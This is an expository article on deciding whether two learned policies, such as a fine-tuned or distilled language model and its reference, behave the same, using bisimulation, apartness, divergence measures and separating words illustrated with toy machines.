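# Do two learned policies behave the same? Finite evidence of difference and proofs of equivalence

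## What does it mean for two policies to behave the same?

Two systems are behaviourally equivalent if they respond alike in every situation an observer could put them in, however different their inner workings. Researchers in process theory, a branch of theoretical computer science, have studied this relation since about 1980, largely so that engineers can check a program against its specification. The same question now comes up for learned systems. A company that retrains a language model, or trains a smaller one to imitate it, usually wants to know whether the new model behaves like the old one and, if not, where they differ.

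If no chance is involved, one recorded run in which two policies respond differently shows that they differ, and anyone can replay it. A million matching runs don't rule out a difference in the next one, so a claim that the policies never differ needs an argument about all runs. Neither kind of evidence means much until "behave" is defined, and the right definition depends on what the observer can see and do.

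### Policies as machines

A policy is a rule that gives, for every history of inputs and outputs, a probability for each next output. For a chess program, the history is the game so far and the outputs are legal moves. Histories can grow without limit, so we generally can't write the rule out as a table. We can describe it with a state machine instead, because each state needs to store only the part of the history that still matters.

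The Moore machine is a simple machine of this kind. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) defines it as a set of states, a set of inputs, a set of outputs, a function that gives the next state for each state and input, and a function that gives the output for each state. To run the machine, an observer reads the output of the starting state, supplies an input, reads the output of the next state, and repeats the last two steps.

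Three toy machines will serve as a running example. Their inputs are 0 and 1, and their only possible answers are "ok" and "no".

- R, the reference machine, has one state. It always answers "ok", and both inputs lead back to the same state.
- V has four states, which count how many 1s have just arrived in a row. An input of 0 resets the count. The answer is "ok" until the count reaches three; from then on it is "no" forever, whatever comes next.
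- W has three states, which count all the 1s so far modulo three. An input of 0 leaves the count alone, and the answer is "ok" in every state.

On the input sequence 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 they run as follows.

| | start | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R answers | ok | ok | ok | ok | ok | ok | ok |
| V's count | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| V answers | ok | ok | ok | ok | ok | ok | no |
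| W's count | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| W answers | ok | ok | ok | ok | ok | ok | ok |

The behaviour of a state is a function that takes any finite sequence of inputs and returns the machine's output after that sequence. Comparing two Moore machines therefore means checking whether two functions are equal (*Coalgebraic Tools for Bisimilarity and Decorated Trace Semantics*, 2015). The functions for R and W return "ok" for every sequence. V's function returns "no" for exactly those sequences that contain 111, which makes 111 a trigger, an input on which V differs from its reference while the two agree on other inputs. R and V match on all seven sequences of length two or less, including the empty one, and on seven of the eight sequences of length three.

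These functions can act as the states of one very large machine. The output of a function is its value on the empty sequence, and an input i moves it to the function whose value on any sequence w is the original's value on i followed by w. *Matching-Logic-Based Understanding of Polynomial Functors and their Initial/Final Models Revisited* (2026) includes a proof that, in its formal theory of Moore machines, every model contains exactly one state for each such function. Each state of an ordinary machine corresponds to one state of the large machine. W's three states and R's single state all correspond to the same one. V's four states correspond to four different ones, so every count that V keeps affects some later answer.

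### Language models as machines

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) defines the state in text generation as the prompt and all the tokens generated so far. Each move appends one token, and an end-of-sequence token leads to a final state that the run never leaves. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that keeping the whole text in the state makes the next step depend on the current state alone. *Trust Region Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the same construction and writes the policy as a map from states to probability distributions over the vocabulary.

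A language model generating text is a Moore machine. The state is the text so far, the output is the entire next-token distribution, and the input is the appended token, whether a sampler drew it from that distribution or a user typed it. Only the sampling is random. The current text and the appended token determine the next state, and much of what follows depends on this.

Three terms describe how pairs of models worth comparing arise. A reference policy is the one we compare another policy to. In the toy example, R is the reference policy for both V and W.

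Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, on new examples or against a reward, which changes its weights. The reference policy is the model before fine-tuning.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the texts or the next-token distributions of another, the teacher. Here the teacher is the reference policy, and the student is often smaller and has a different architecture.

### The same to whom?

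Process theorists have never settled on one definition of sameness. In *The Linear Time – Branching Time Spectrum*, van Glabbeek (1990) argued that they should work out which definition suits which application instead of looking for the "true" one. He compared eleven definitions by imagining a process inside a black box, watched by an observer. The simplest box displays the current action, and the observer writes down the sequence of actions, called a trace. Two processes with the same set of traces are trace equivalent. Other boxes add switches that block chosen actions, lamps that show which actions are available, or an undo button. With extra equipment, the observer can still tell apart every pair of processes they could before, and possibly more. Trace equivalence is the coarsest of the eleven definitions, and bisimulation equivalence, which also compares the choices open at each stage,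 is the finest.

The standard example is the pair of processes a(b+c) and ab+ac, where the plus sign means a choice. The first performs a and then allows either b or c. The second chooses a branch as it performs a, and only b can follow on one branch and only c on the other. Both have the same four traces, which Noll and Thiemann (2025) list in *Strong Bisimulation* as the empty trace, a, ab and ac. An observer with van Glabbeek's switches can still tell them apart by blocking c. After a, the first process still goes on to b, but the second sometimes stalls.

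Textbooks often illustrate the pair with two vending machines. One takes a coin and then lets the customer choose tea or coffee, while the other picks the drink itself when the coin drops. *Library-Grade Modal Logic* (2026) reports a proof, checked by the proof assistant Lean, that the two are not bisimilar. The difference matters to a customer who wants tea, but not to someone auditing the sales log.

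The distinction matters in engineering too. *Process Equivalence Problems as Energy Games* (Bisping, 2023) compares Peterson's algorithm, a classic method for keeping two programs from using the same resource at once, with a specification of what such a method should do. When internal steps are ignored, the two have the same traces and each can imitate the other's options, but they are not bisimilar. The specification guarantees certain kinds of progress that the algorithm, in this model, does not, and an engineer who compared only traces would miss this difference. *One Energy Game for the Spectrum between Branching Bisimilarity and Weak Trace Semantics* (Bisping and Jansen, 2024) treats equivalence as the absence of possibilities to distinguish. On that view, a claim of sameness is incomplete until it names those possibilities. There are many to choose from, since Bisping and Jansen count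 155 notions of observability in van Glabbeek's later work on systems with internal steps.

### Why the gap closes for language models

Fortunately, much of this variety disappears when an action can lead from a given state to only one next state. For such deterministic systems, trace equivalence and bisimilarity coincide, a theorem that Noll and Thiemann credit to David Park's work of 1981. The proof is short:

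1. Pair up every two states, one from each system, that have the same traces.
2. Suppose one state of a pair allows an action a. Some trace then begins with a, and the partner has that trace too, so the partner also allows a.
3. Each of the two states has exactly one successor after a. The traces of that successor are what remains of the traces that begin with a, once a is removed.
4. These remainders agree, so the two successors have the same traces and form a pair as well. No later step can break the match.

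The third step fails for the process ab+ac. After a, the process has two successors, one that allows only b and one that allows only c, and its trace set combines the traces of both. A somewhat weaker condition than determinism is enough. *A short introduction to process theory* (2016) calls a system determinate if any two states reachable by the same sequence of actions are bisimilar, and states that the two equivalences coincide for all such systems. The textbook *Operational methods in semantics* (2025) gives a similar argument for processes that also take invisible steps.

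For a Moore machine, the trace has to record outputs as well as inputs. R and V both accept every sequence of 0s and 1s, so a list of accepted inputs can't distinguish them. The earlier argument still holds when traces include outputs, and a language model is a Moore machine. Two language models with the same vocabulary therefore behave the same exactly when their next-token distributions agree on every history. An observer who understands the models' branching structure can't distinguish any more models than one who can only supply histories and read the distributions.

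Requiring two policies to behave the same on every history is a strong demand, because it includes texts that no user has ever typed. For a model that accepts a few thousand tokens, there are far more of these than anyone could try. The requirement excludes only histories that cannot arise, for instance because an interface strips certain tokens from the prompt.

### Text, probabilities and internals

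In practice, people have different levels of access to a language model. Some observers see sampled text, some see probabilities, and some see internals. The first two kinds have black-box access, which means they see only outputs. White-box access adds the weights and internal activations.

The text observer sees one sampled continuation per run. A typical language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so it can produce any text. Trace equivalence, which compares only which traces are possible, would therefore count any two such models with the same vocabulary as equal. To distinguish them, the observer needs repeated runs to estimate how often each text appears. Suppose that on some history a policy P answers "ok" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1, while a policy Q answers them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. A single "ok" is consistent with both policies,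 but over a thousand runs P would answer "ok" about 900 times and Q about 600, which is enough to tell them apart. If the interface always returns the most probable token, however, both policies answer "ok" every time, and no number of runs on this history will separate them.

The probability observer gets 0.9 and 0.6 with one query each. With ordinary sampling and unlimited runs, the text observer would reach the same conclusion about whether two models agree at a history. The two observers therefore differ more in how many queries they need than in what they count as the same behavior. Both must still pick the right history, because R and V look identical to them until someone supplies three 1s in a row.

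Comparing policies by their internals uses a different relation. R has one state and W has three, but no input will ever reveal this difference. *A short introduction to process theory* gives a more practical example, a network connection that receives data at two ports and passes it on at a third. One design stores which port each item came from and another does not. Since nothing later depends on the port, the two designs are bisimilar. Neural networks can also differ internally without behaving differently. If an engineer swaps two units in a hidden layer along with all their connections, many weights change position but the output stays the same, apart from rounding.

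Most people who ask whether two policies behave the same do not want W to count as different from R. Similarly, the first property Noll and Thiemann want from a behavioural equivalence is that it distinguishes fewer processes than a comparison of the full state diagrams does. Internals can still be good evidence about behaviour, but they need interpretation. V and W both contain a counter of 1s, and an inspector who found both would still have to establish that only V's counter ever affects the answer.

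### Measuring a difference

Exact agreement is a yes-or-no test that two separately trained models will almost never pass, so it helps to measure how far apart their output distributions are. The next two measures compare outputs at a single history. A behavioural distance also accounts for everything that can follow that history, which makes it more complicated to define.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. It equals half the sum of the differences over the single outcomes:

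TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

For the policies P and Q above, the total variation distance is ½ (|0.9 − 0.6| + |0.1 − 0.4|) = 0.3. This distance determines how well an observer can tell the policies apart from one answer. If a fair coin flip decides which policy answers, the observer's best strategy is to guess P after "ok" and Q after "no". This succeeds with probability ½ · 0.9 + ½ · 0.4 = 0.65, which is ½ plus half the distance. The success probability ranges from ½ at distance 0, where the answer gives no information about which policy produced it, to 1 at distance 1, where a single answer always identifies the policy.

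KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average log ratio of the probabilities that two distributions give to samples from the first:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log (P(x) / Q(x))

With natural logarithms, the example gives KL(P‖Q) = 0.9 · log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226, while KL(Q‖P) ≈ 0.311. The order matters, so KL divergence is not a distance in the usual sense. It also has no upper limit. On a history that contains 111, R gives "ok" probability 1 and V gives it probability 0, so the total variation distance is 1 and the KL divergence is infinite.

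KL divergence is popular for language models because it adds up over a text. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) uses the chain rule to show that the divergence between two models' distributions over complete texts equals the expected sum of their token-by-token divergences, averaged over texts that the first model generates. When a model acts as an agent and software decodes its text into actions, the same rule splits the divergence between texts into the divergence between actions plus the average divergence between wordings of the same action. Two agents that issue the same commands in different words therefore behave the same to someone who sees only the commands, but not to someone who reads the text.

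Some training methods use KL divergence to keep a fine-tuned model close to its reference. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* describes the usual form, which subtracts a penalty from the reward at each token, proportional to the KL divergence between the new policy and the original. *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the penalty is meant to stop the new policy from drifting to outputs where the learned reward is unreliable. Its own recipe, like several earlier ones, sets the penalty to zero, which saves the memory and computation a reference policy would need. Fine-tuning alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a model has stayed close to its original.

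Even where the penalty applies, it is an average over the histories that come up in training, and an average can be small even when behavior changes completely on one history. If R and V receive three inputs from a fair coin, the total variation distance after the third is 0 on seven of the eight possible histories and 1 on the other, so the average is 0.125. If V needed twenty 1s in a row and there were twenty inputs, the average would be about one in a million, but the distance on the triggering history would still be 1.

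## Why does a difference have a finite witness while sameness needs coinduction?

The input sequence 111 is finite evidence, called a witness, that R and V differ, and anyone can check it. No single sequence could show that R and W never differ. *Relating Apartness and Bisimulation* (Geuvers and Jacobs, 2021) formalizes this contrast with one set of rules for sameness and another for difference, and proves that each is the negation of the other.

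### Rules for sameness and for difference

Geuvers and Jacobs begin with deterministic automata, which are Moore machines with two possible outputs, so their rules apply to R, V and W without changes. Here, out(p) is the output of state p, and p·i is the state that p moves to on input i.

A relation S between states is a bisimulation if it meets one condition:

- If S(p, q), then out(p) = out(q), and S(p·i, q·i) for every input i.

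A relation D is an apartness relation if it obeys two rules:

- Output rule: if out(p) ≠ out(q), then D(p, q).
- Step rule: if D(p·i, q·i) for at least one input i, then D(p, q).

The condition on S limits which pairs S may contain, while the rules for D require D to contain certain pairs. The empty relation is therefore a bisimulation, and the relation that contains every pair is an apartness relation, though neither is useful. Two states are bisimilar if at least one bisimulation contains the pair, and apart if every apartness relation contains it.

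It may sound hard to show that a pair belongs to every apartness relation. In fact a chain of rule applications is enough, because all apartness relations obey the same two rules. Such a chain is a derivation. Call R's only state r, and call V's states v0 to v3 after the count that each one stores. The derivation for R and V has four lines:

1. r and v3 are apart by the output rule, since r answers "ok" and v3 answers "no".
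2. r and v2 are apart by the step rule, since input 1 leads to r and v3.
3. r and v1 are apart by the step rule, since input 1 leads to r and v2.
4. r and v0 are apart by the step rule, since input 1 leads to r and v1.

Reading the inputs from line 4 back to line 2 gives 1, 1, 1, which is V's trigger. For deterministic machines, every derivation starts with one comparison of outputs and then adds one input per line, so it contains the same information as a separating input sequence.

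A difference has a finite witness even when the system has infinitely many states. *Proving Behavioural Apartness* (Turkenburg, Beohar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an infinite system whose states output the Fibonacci numbers 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on, one per state. The first two states both output 1, but their successors output 1 and 2, so a two-line derivation shows that the first two states are apart.

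### A finite relation that covers every run

Coinduction proves that two states never differ by exhibiting a relation that every step preserves. Call W's states w0, w1 and w2 after the count that each one stores. A natural first attempt relates only the two starting states, r and w0. Their outputs agree, and input 0 leaves both where they are, but input 1 leads to r and w1, a pair that the relation doesn't contain. Adding that pair creates a need for r and w2. From there input 1 leads back to r and w0, so nothing more is missing:

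S = {(r, w0), (r, w1), (r, w2)}

The check compares outputs for three pairs, all "ok" against "ok", and follows six steps, one for each pair and input. Input 0 leaves each pair unchanged, and input 1 moves it to the next pair in the cycle. S is therefore a bisimulation, so R and W behave the same. The lecture course *An Introduction to Bisimulation and Coinduction* (Sangiorgi, 2012) has several exercises where the first guess fails at one step and adding the missing pair repairs it.

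This argument is sound because any real difference must appear after finitely many steps. It can look circular, since r and w0 match because r and w1 do, which match because r and w2 do, which match because r and w0 do. But if some pairs in S were apart, we could choose the shortest derivation for any such pair. Its last line can't use the output rule, since the outputs agree in all three pairs. It must use the step rule, so the lines above it form a shorter derivation for a successor pair. That pair is also in S, which contradicts our choice of the shortest derivation.

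The coinductive proof for R and W is finite, with three pairs and nine checks. It covers the runs on all of the infinitely many input sequences because none of them takes the two machines outside S. People sometimes conclude that a coinductive proof must be infinitely long because coinductively defined sets can also be described in terms of infinite proofs, as Sangiorgi does alongside the description used here. For R and W, the infinite proof would go round the cycle of three pairs forever, and S is a finite description of it.

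Other bisimulations contain infinitely many pairs but can still be easy to describe and check. Ponse (1996), in *Computable Processes and Bisimulation Equivalence*, compares a process that steps through the natural numbers, performing the action a at each step, with a one-state process that performs a in a loop. The bisimulation pairs every natural number with the single state, and the same short argument works for every pair. Larger equivalence proofs depend on finding compact descriptions like this one.

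### Why each notion is the negation of the other

A relation is a bisimulation exactly when its complement, the set of all pairs that it leaves out, is an apartness relation. Geuvers and Jacobs prove this by rewriting the definition:

1. S is a bisimulation when, for all p and q, S(p, q) implies that the outputs agree and that every input leads to a pair in S.
2. An implication is equivalent to its contrapositive. If the outputs of p and q differ, or if some input leads to a pair outside S, then the pair p, q is itself outside S.
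3. Let D be the complement of S, so that "outside S" means "in D". If the outputs differ, then D(p, q). If some input leads to a pair in D, then D(p, q).

Line 3 consists of the output rule and the step rule. Each rewriting is an equivalence, so the argument works in both directions.

So two states are bisimilar exactly when they are not apart. If some bisimulation contains the pair, its complement is an apartness relation that lacks the pair, so the states aren't apart. Conversely, if the states aren't apart, some apartness relation lacks the pair, and its complement is a bisimulation that contains the pair. Any two policies are therefore either the same or different, although people may be unable to find out which.

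### Least and greatest fixed points

Difference and sameness are exact opposites, but only difference has finite derivations. This is because mathematicians build the set of differing pairs by starting with no pairs and adding to it, while they build the set of equivalent pairs by starting with every pair and removing those that differ.

Given a set X of pairs, let the operation Diff return all the pairs that the apartness rules yield from X in one step, which are those whose outputs differ and those that some input moves into X. Let Same return the pairs whose outputs agree and that every input moves into X. Both operations are monotone, meaning that enlarging X never removes anything from the result. A fixed point of an operation is a set that the operation leaves unchanged. The least fixed point lies inside all the others, and the greatest contains all the others.

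Apartness is the least fixed point of Diff, and we build it by applying Diff repeatedly, starting from the empty set. Bisimilarity is the greatest fixed point of Same, and we build it by applying Same repeatedly, starting from the set of all pairs and removing pairs as we go. The table shows both constructions for the seven pairs that consist of r and a state of V or W.

| Round | Diff: states apart from r so far | Same: states that may still match r |
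|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | v0, v1, v2, v3, w0, w1, w2 |
| 1 | v3 | v0, v1, v2, w0, w1, w2 |
| 2 | v3, v2 | v0, v1, w0, w1, w2 |
| 3 | v3, v2, v1 | v0, w0, w1, w2 |
| 4 | v3, v2, v1, v0 | w0, w1, w2 |
| 5 | no change | no change |

In every row the two columns are complements. After round n, the middle column holds the states that some sequence of fewer than n inputs separates from r. Once a state enters that column it stays there, and the record of how it got there is a derivation of its difference from r. The right-hand column holds the states that have not yet been separated from r. In round 3, v0 and w0 are both still in that column, and nothing in the table up to that point shows which will leave and which will stay.

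If the machines have infinitely many states, the rounds may go on forever, but every pair in the least fixed point still enters at some finite round. This is because the step rule has a single premise, so a pair enters one round after the successor pair that justifies it. A pair that enters at round n has a derivation of at most n lines.

Sameness can't be built up from the empty set as difference can. Applying Same to the empty set returns the empty set, because every pair of states moves to another pair on every input, and the empty set contains no pairs. The least fixed point of Same is therefore empty, and under that definition R would not be the same as itself. An inductive proof needs a base case, and a machine that runs forever has no final step to provide one. The greatest fixed point of Diff fails in the opposite way. It contains every pair, because the supposed difference can always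 be one step later and never appear.

Sangiorgi proves for monotone operations in general that both kinds of fixed point exist. For bisimilarity the proof goes as follows:

1. Let T be the union of all bisimulations. A bisimulation is a set X with X ⊆ Same(X).
2. Since X ⊆ T, monotonicity gives Same(X) ⊆ Same(T). Every bisimulation X therefore lies inside Same(T), and so does their union, which means that T ⊆ Same(T).
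3. Applying Same to both sides gives Same(T) ⊆ Same(Same(T)). This makes Same(T) a bisimulation, so it is one of the sets in the union and lies inside T.
4. T and Same(T) contain each other, so they are equal. Every fixed point of Same is a bisimulation, which makes T the greatest one.

This theorem lets us prove that R and W match without computing T. Any bisimulation that relates their starting states is enough, because the theorem guarantees that T contains it.

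### What a program can confirm

A property is semi-decidable if a program can confirm it whenever it holds, though the program may run forever when it does not. Difference is semi-decidable for any two deterministic machines whose outputs and next states a program can compute. The program tries every input sequence on both machines, shortest first, and stops at the first disagreement. For R and V it stops at 111, the fifteenth sequence if the empty one counts as the first. For R and W it never stops, and however long it runs without finding a disagreement, that does not prove the two machines behave the same.

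Ponse studied processes in which an action may lead to several next states, but a program can compute the full, finite list of next steps from each state. Difference is still semi-decidable for these processes, because a program can search through all finite derivations. Ponse proved that bisimilarity for them is complete for Π⁰₁, the class of problems whose negation is semi-decidable. This means bisimilarity is as hard as any problem in the class, so no program can decide it in general.

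No program can always decide whether two policies behave the same, even when both are deterministic machines. The proof is a reduction from the halting problem. Take any program M, and build a policy that ignores the content of its inputs and runs M for one more step each time an input arrives. The policy answers "ok" while M is running and "no" once M has halted. It is bisimilar to R, which always answers "ok", exactly when M never halts. A program that could always decide sameness could therefore decide whether any program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

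Because sameness is undecidable for such policies, no computable formula can take two of them and return a bound on how long a separating sequence might be. If one could, searching up to that bound would decide sameness. For the same reason, no sound, mechanically checkable proof system can prove every true claim that two policies are the same. If one could, a program could search for a proof and a separating sequence at the same time, and one of the searches would always succeed, which would again decide sameness.

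Ponse found a related obstacle. Some computable processes are bisimilar, but no program can list the pairs of any bisimulation between them. That can't happen with deterministic machines, because a program can list the pairs of states they reach on each input sequence, and those pairs form a bisimulation if the machines behave the same. The only difficulty for these machines is proving that no bad pair will ever turn up.

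None of these limits apply to machines with finitely many states. They have finitely many pairs, so the rounds of Diff and Same must eventually stop changing, and a program can then determine the answer. Semi-decidability also doesn't guarantee a fast search. If V needed twenty 1s in a row, a search that tried shorter sequences first would go through about two million sequences before it found the difference.

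### The origin in real numbers

Apartness is much older than process theory. Geuvers and Jacobs trace the idea to L. E. J. Brouwer, the Dutch founder of intuitionism, and credit Arend Heyting with its first axioms, in 1927. Brouwer held that mathematicians may assert that something exists only if they can construct it. In this setting, a real number is a procedure that produces better and better approximations. Two numbers are apart if, at some stage, the approximations guarantee a positive gap between them. Constructive mathematicians take apartness as basic and define equality as its negation.

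When probabilities are real numbers, the point applies even to policies with a single state. Suppose one policy answers "ok" with probability 1/3 and another with probability 0.33334, and an observer can compute each number to any chosen precision. With an error of up to 0.00001, the possible ranges are 0.33332 to 0.33334 for the first policy and 0.33333 to 0.33335 for the second. These overlap, so the observer can't yet tell whether the probabilities differ. With an error of up to 0.000001, the ranges are 0.333332 to 0.333334 and 0.333339 to 0.333341, which don't overlap, so the probabilities must differ. If both probabilities were exactly 1/3, the ranges would overlap at every precision, and the computation alone would never establish equality.

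With exact real probabilities, even the output rule involves a search. Difference is still semi-decidable, because a program can alternate between trying longer histories and computing more digits for the histories it has already tried. The witness is a history and a precision at which the ranges no longer overlap. A deployed model stores each probability with a fixed number of digits, so a program can compare two stored numbers directly, without this search.

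In Heyting's tradition, an apartness relation must have three properties: nothing is apart from itself, the order of the two things doesn't matter, and if x and y are apart then any z is apart from x or from y. Geuvers and Jacobs call the last property co-transitivity and show that it is the counterpart of transitivity for equality. It helps when comparing more than two models. R and V give different answers to 111, so any third policy differs from at least one of them on that input.

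Geuvers and Jacobs depart from Brouwer by using classical logic, in which a proof that two policies can't be bisimilar counts as a proof that they are apart. Such a proof guarantees that the search for a separating history will end, but it needn't provide the history or a limit on how long the search will take.

### Where finite derivations run out

When an action can lead to several next states, the step rule needs a stronger premise. In *Relating Apartness and Branching Bisimulation Games* (Rot, Junges and Beohar, 2024), two states are apart if one of them has an a-step to a state that is apart from every state the other can reach by an a-step. For example, the process ab+ac from the previous section has an a-step to a state that allows only b. The only state that a(b+c) can reach by an a-step allows both b and c, so these two states are apart, and therefore the starting states are too.

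Rot and colleagues relate such derivations to a game between two players, Spoiler and Duplicator. Each round, Spoiler takes a step in either process, and Duplicator has to answer with the same action in the other. Spoiler wins if Duplicator can't answer, and Duplicator wins if Spoiler has no move left or the game goes on forever. Colin Stirling had shown that two states are bisimilar exactly when Duplicator has a winning strategy. Rot and colleagues proved that they are apart exactly when Spoiler has one, assuming that each action leads from a state to only finitely many next states.

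Without this assumption, the derivations could be infinite. For a fixed winning strategy for Spoiler, the possible games form a tree that branches wherever Duplicator has a choice. By König's lemma, an infinite tree in which every node has finitely many children has an endless branch. Duplicator would win the game along that branch, which a winning strategy for Spoiler rules out, so the tree is finite and can be read as a finite derivation.

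This argument fails when a state can have infinitely many next states, as an example in *Modal Logic and the Approximation Induction Principle* (Gazda and Fokkink, 2009) shows. Let s be a process whose first a-step leads to one of infinitely many states p0, p1, p2, ..., where pk performs exactly k more a-steps and then stops. Let t be a process with the same options plus an a-step to a state e that performs a forever. Both processes have a-paths of every finite length, but only t has an infinite one.

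No test of fixed length separates s and t. If the players agree to stop after a thousand rounds, Duplicator can answer a step to e with a step to p1000 and last the whole game. Without a limit, Spoiler wins by moving from t to e. Duplicator has to answer with a move to some pk and is stuck after k more rounds. Every game played this way ends, but there is no upper bound on its length because Duplicator can choose any k.

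The derivations show the same problem. One line proves that e and p0 are apart, since e can perform a and p0 can't. Proving that e and pk are apart takes k + 1 lines. The rule for concluding that t and s are apart has all of these results as premises, so it has infinitely many premises, with longer and longer derivations. In a construction by rounds like the one in the table, t and s would enter only after all the finite rounds. Hennessy–Milner logic, which Gazda and Fokkink use to describe what a process can do step by step, has no finite formula that distinguishes s from t. Richer logics do have one, expressing that a can go on forever, but no finite number of observed steps can confirm it.

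Infinite branching causes this trouble only when both processes have it. *Equivalence-Checking on Infinite-State Systems*, a survey by Kučera and Jančar, proves that two processes are bisimilar if they match to every finite depth and at least one of them is finitely branching. In the easier half of the proof, the other process makes a step. For each depth, the finitely branching process has a reply that matches to that depth. It has only finitely many replies, so one of them works for infinitely many depths. A reply that works for a large depth also works for every smaller one, so that single reply matches to every depth. An engineer who compares an implementation with a finitely branching specification can therefore rely on finite witnesses, however the implementation branches.

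For finitely branching processes, sameness amounts to a countable list of checks, one for each depth. It is much harder to define when both sides may branch infinitely. *Bisimilarity is not Borel* (2012) proves that bisimilarity is Σ¹₁-complete for a class of countable systems with infinite branching. It therefore cannot be defined from finite observations using only "not" and countable "and" and "or", however often they are nested. Some differences then have no finite witness, so the asymmetry between difference and sameness no longer holds.

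A poorly chosen rule can also prevent a finite derivation. Turkenburg and colleagues point out that negating one standard definition of bisimulation for probabilistic processes gives a rule with infinitely many cases to check, even if the process has only a few states. Their replacement rule restores finite derivations by comparing the total probability of moving into each group of states not yet shown to be apart.

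A language model treated as a Moore machine has no infinite branching, however large its vocabulary. Duplicator never has a choice, so any difference between two models with the same vocabulary has a single finite history as its witness.

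## What does a witness look like, and how is a short one found?

For deterministic machines, a witness is a word (a finite sequence of inputs) after which the outputs differ. In a machine with n states, any two states either agree on every word or disagree after some word of at most n − 2 inputs. The same bound holds for two separate machines if n counts the states of both. R and V have five states in total, so if they differ, they do so after some word of at most three inputs, which is the length of V's trigger, 111.

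The bound goes back to Moore (1956), in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*. Ginsburg (1958), in *On the Length of the Smallest Uniform Experiment Which Distinguishes the Terminal States of a Machine*, finds it implicit in one of Moore's proofs. Ginsburg gives the bound as n − 1 because in his machines a state's output appears only when the next input arrives, so the observer needs one more input.

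### Splitting states into blocks

The argument uses partition refinement, a version of the rounds of Same that covers all pairs of states at once. States not yet separated share a group, called a block. Round 0 separates states with different outputs. Each later round separates states that some input takes to different blocks, and the procedure ends when a round separates no states. For R and V together, the rounds go as follows.

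| Round | Blocks | Reason for the split |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | {r, v0, v1, v2}, {v3} | only v3 answers "no" |
| 1 | {r, v0, v1}, {v2}, {v3} | input 1 takes v2 to v3 |
| 2 | {r, v0}, {v1}, {v2}, {v3} | input 1 takes v1 to v2 |
| 3 | {r}, {v0}, {v1}, {v2}, {v3} | input 1 takes v0 to v1 but leaves r in place |

After round k, two states share a block exactly when no word of k or fewer inputs separates them. The bound then follows from counting blocks:

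1. If any two states differ, round 0 produces at least two blocks. With only one block, every state would have the same output and no word could separate anything.
2. Each round depends only on the blocks that the previous round left. If a round splits nothing, the next one starts from the same blocks and splits nothing either, so the procedure is over.
3. Every round before that adds at least one block, and n states can't fill more than n blocks. Starting from two blocks, at most n − 2 rounds can add one.

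If the states have ten different outputs, the count starts from ten blocks and the bound falls to n − 10. With only two outputs, the bound is n − 2, and no smaller bound works for every machine. For example, a version of V that waits for k 1s in a row has k + 1 states and R adds one more, so n = k + 2. The shortest separating word has k inputs, which is n − 2.

Refinement is much faster than trying words in order of length. If V needed twenty 1s in a row, twenty rounds on the 22 states would be enough. But refinement needs a full table of the states and where each input leads, which an observer with black-box access doesn't have. A language model has a separate state for every possible text, so nobody could write out its table even with white-box access.

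With the bound, tests can also prove equivalence. An observer who knows that R and W have four states in total can prove that they agree by trying all seven words of up to two inputs.

For a machine with n states and m transitions, Moore's procedure finds shortest separating words for all pairs of states in time proportional to mn. Smetsers, Moerman and Jansen (2016), in *Minimal Separating Sequences for All Pairs of States*, reduced this to m log n. Groote, Martens and de Vink (2023), in *Lowerbounds for Bisimulation by Partition Refinement*, proved that any algorithm that decides bisimilarity by partition refinement needs on the order of (m + n) log n steps in the worst case, even for deterministic systems, so there is little room to make the method faster.

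### A logic for choices

When an action can lead to several next states, a word may not be enough. The processes a(b+c) and ab+ac have the same traces, so a witness against them has to describe choices as well as sequences. Matthew Hennessy and Robin Milner introduced a small logic for this in 1980. Its formulas describe what a state can do, and they have four forms:

- tt is true of every state.
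- ⟨a⟩φ, called an observation, is true of a state if at least one of its a-steps leads to a state where φ is true.
- ¬φ is true where φ is false.
- φ ∧ ψ is true where both φ and ψ are true.

The following formula is true of a(b+c) and false of ab+ac:

⟨a⟩(⟨b⟩tt ∧ ⟨c⟩tt)

It means that some a-step leads to a state that allows both b and c. The formula ⟨a⟩¬⟨c⟩tt separates the processes the other way round. It is true of ab+ac, which has an a-step after which c is impossible, and false of a(b+c).

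The Hennessy–Milner theorem covers finitely branching systems. In such systems, two states are bisimilar exactly when the same formulas are true of both. Any two states that aren't bisimilar therefore have a distinguishing formula, which is true of one and false of the other. The proof builds the formula along the derivation that the states are apart:

1. Suppose s has an a-step to a state s′ that is apart from every state t can reach by an a-step. Call those states t1, ..., tj.
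2. The derivation that s′ and ti are apart is shorter than the one for s and t. By induction, there is a formula φi that is true of s′ and false of ti.
3. The formula ⟨a⟩(φ1 ∧ ... ∧ φj) is then true of s, because of the step to s′. It is false of t, because each state that t can reach makes one of the parts false.

If t has the decisive step instead, the same construction gives a formula that is true of t, and we put ¬ in front to reverse it. The third step needs finite branching, since a formula can't have infinitely many parts. In a deterministic machine j is never more than one, so the formula needs no ∧ and reduces to a word. If we add a formula "no" that is true of the states that answer "no", the witness against V is ⟨1⟩⟨1⟩⟨1⟩no.

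### From splits to formulas

In 1990 Rance Cleaveland showed how to extract a distinguishing formula from partition refinement. His algorithm records the reason for each split and works backwards from the split that separated the two states. On a(b+c) and ab+ac it can go like this:

1. The first round separates states by the actions they allow. The state that a(b+c) reaches after a gets a block to itself, with the formula ⟨b⟩tt ∧ ⟨c⟩tt.
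2. In the second round, a(b+c) has an a-step into that block and ab+ac doesn't, so the two processes split.
3. Putting ⟨a⟩ in front of the block's formula gives the distinguishing formula above.

Cleaveland's algorithm takes time proportional to mn for a system with n states and m transitions. *Explaining Behavioural Inequivalence Generically in Quasilinear Time* (Wißmann, Milius and Schröder, 2021) reduces this to (m + n) log n, which matches the bound for partition refinement. With a million states and ten million transitions, ignoring constant factors, this reduces the number of steps from ten trillion to about 220 million.

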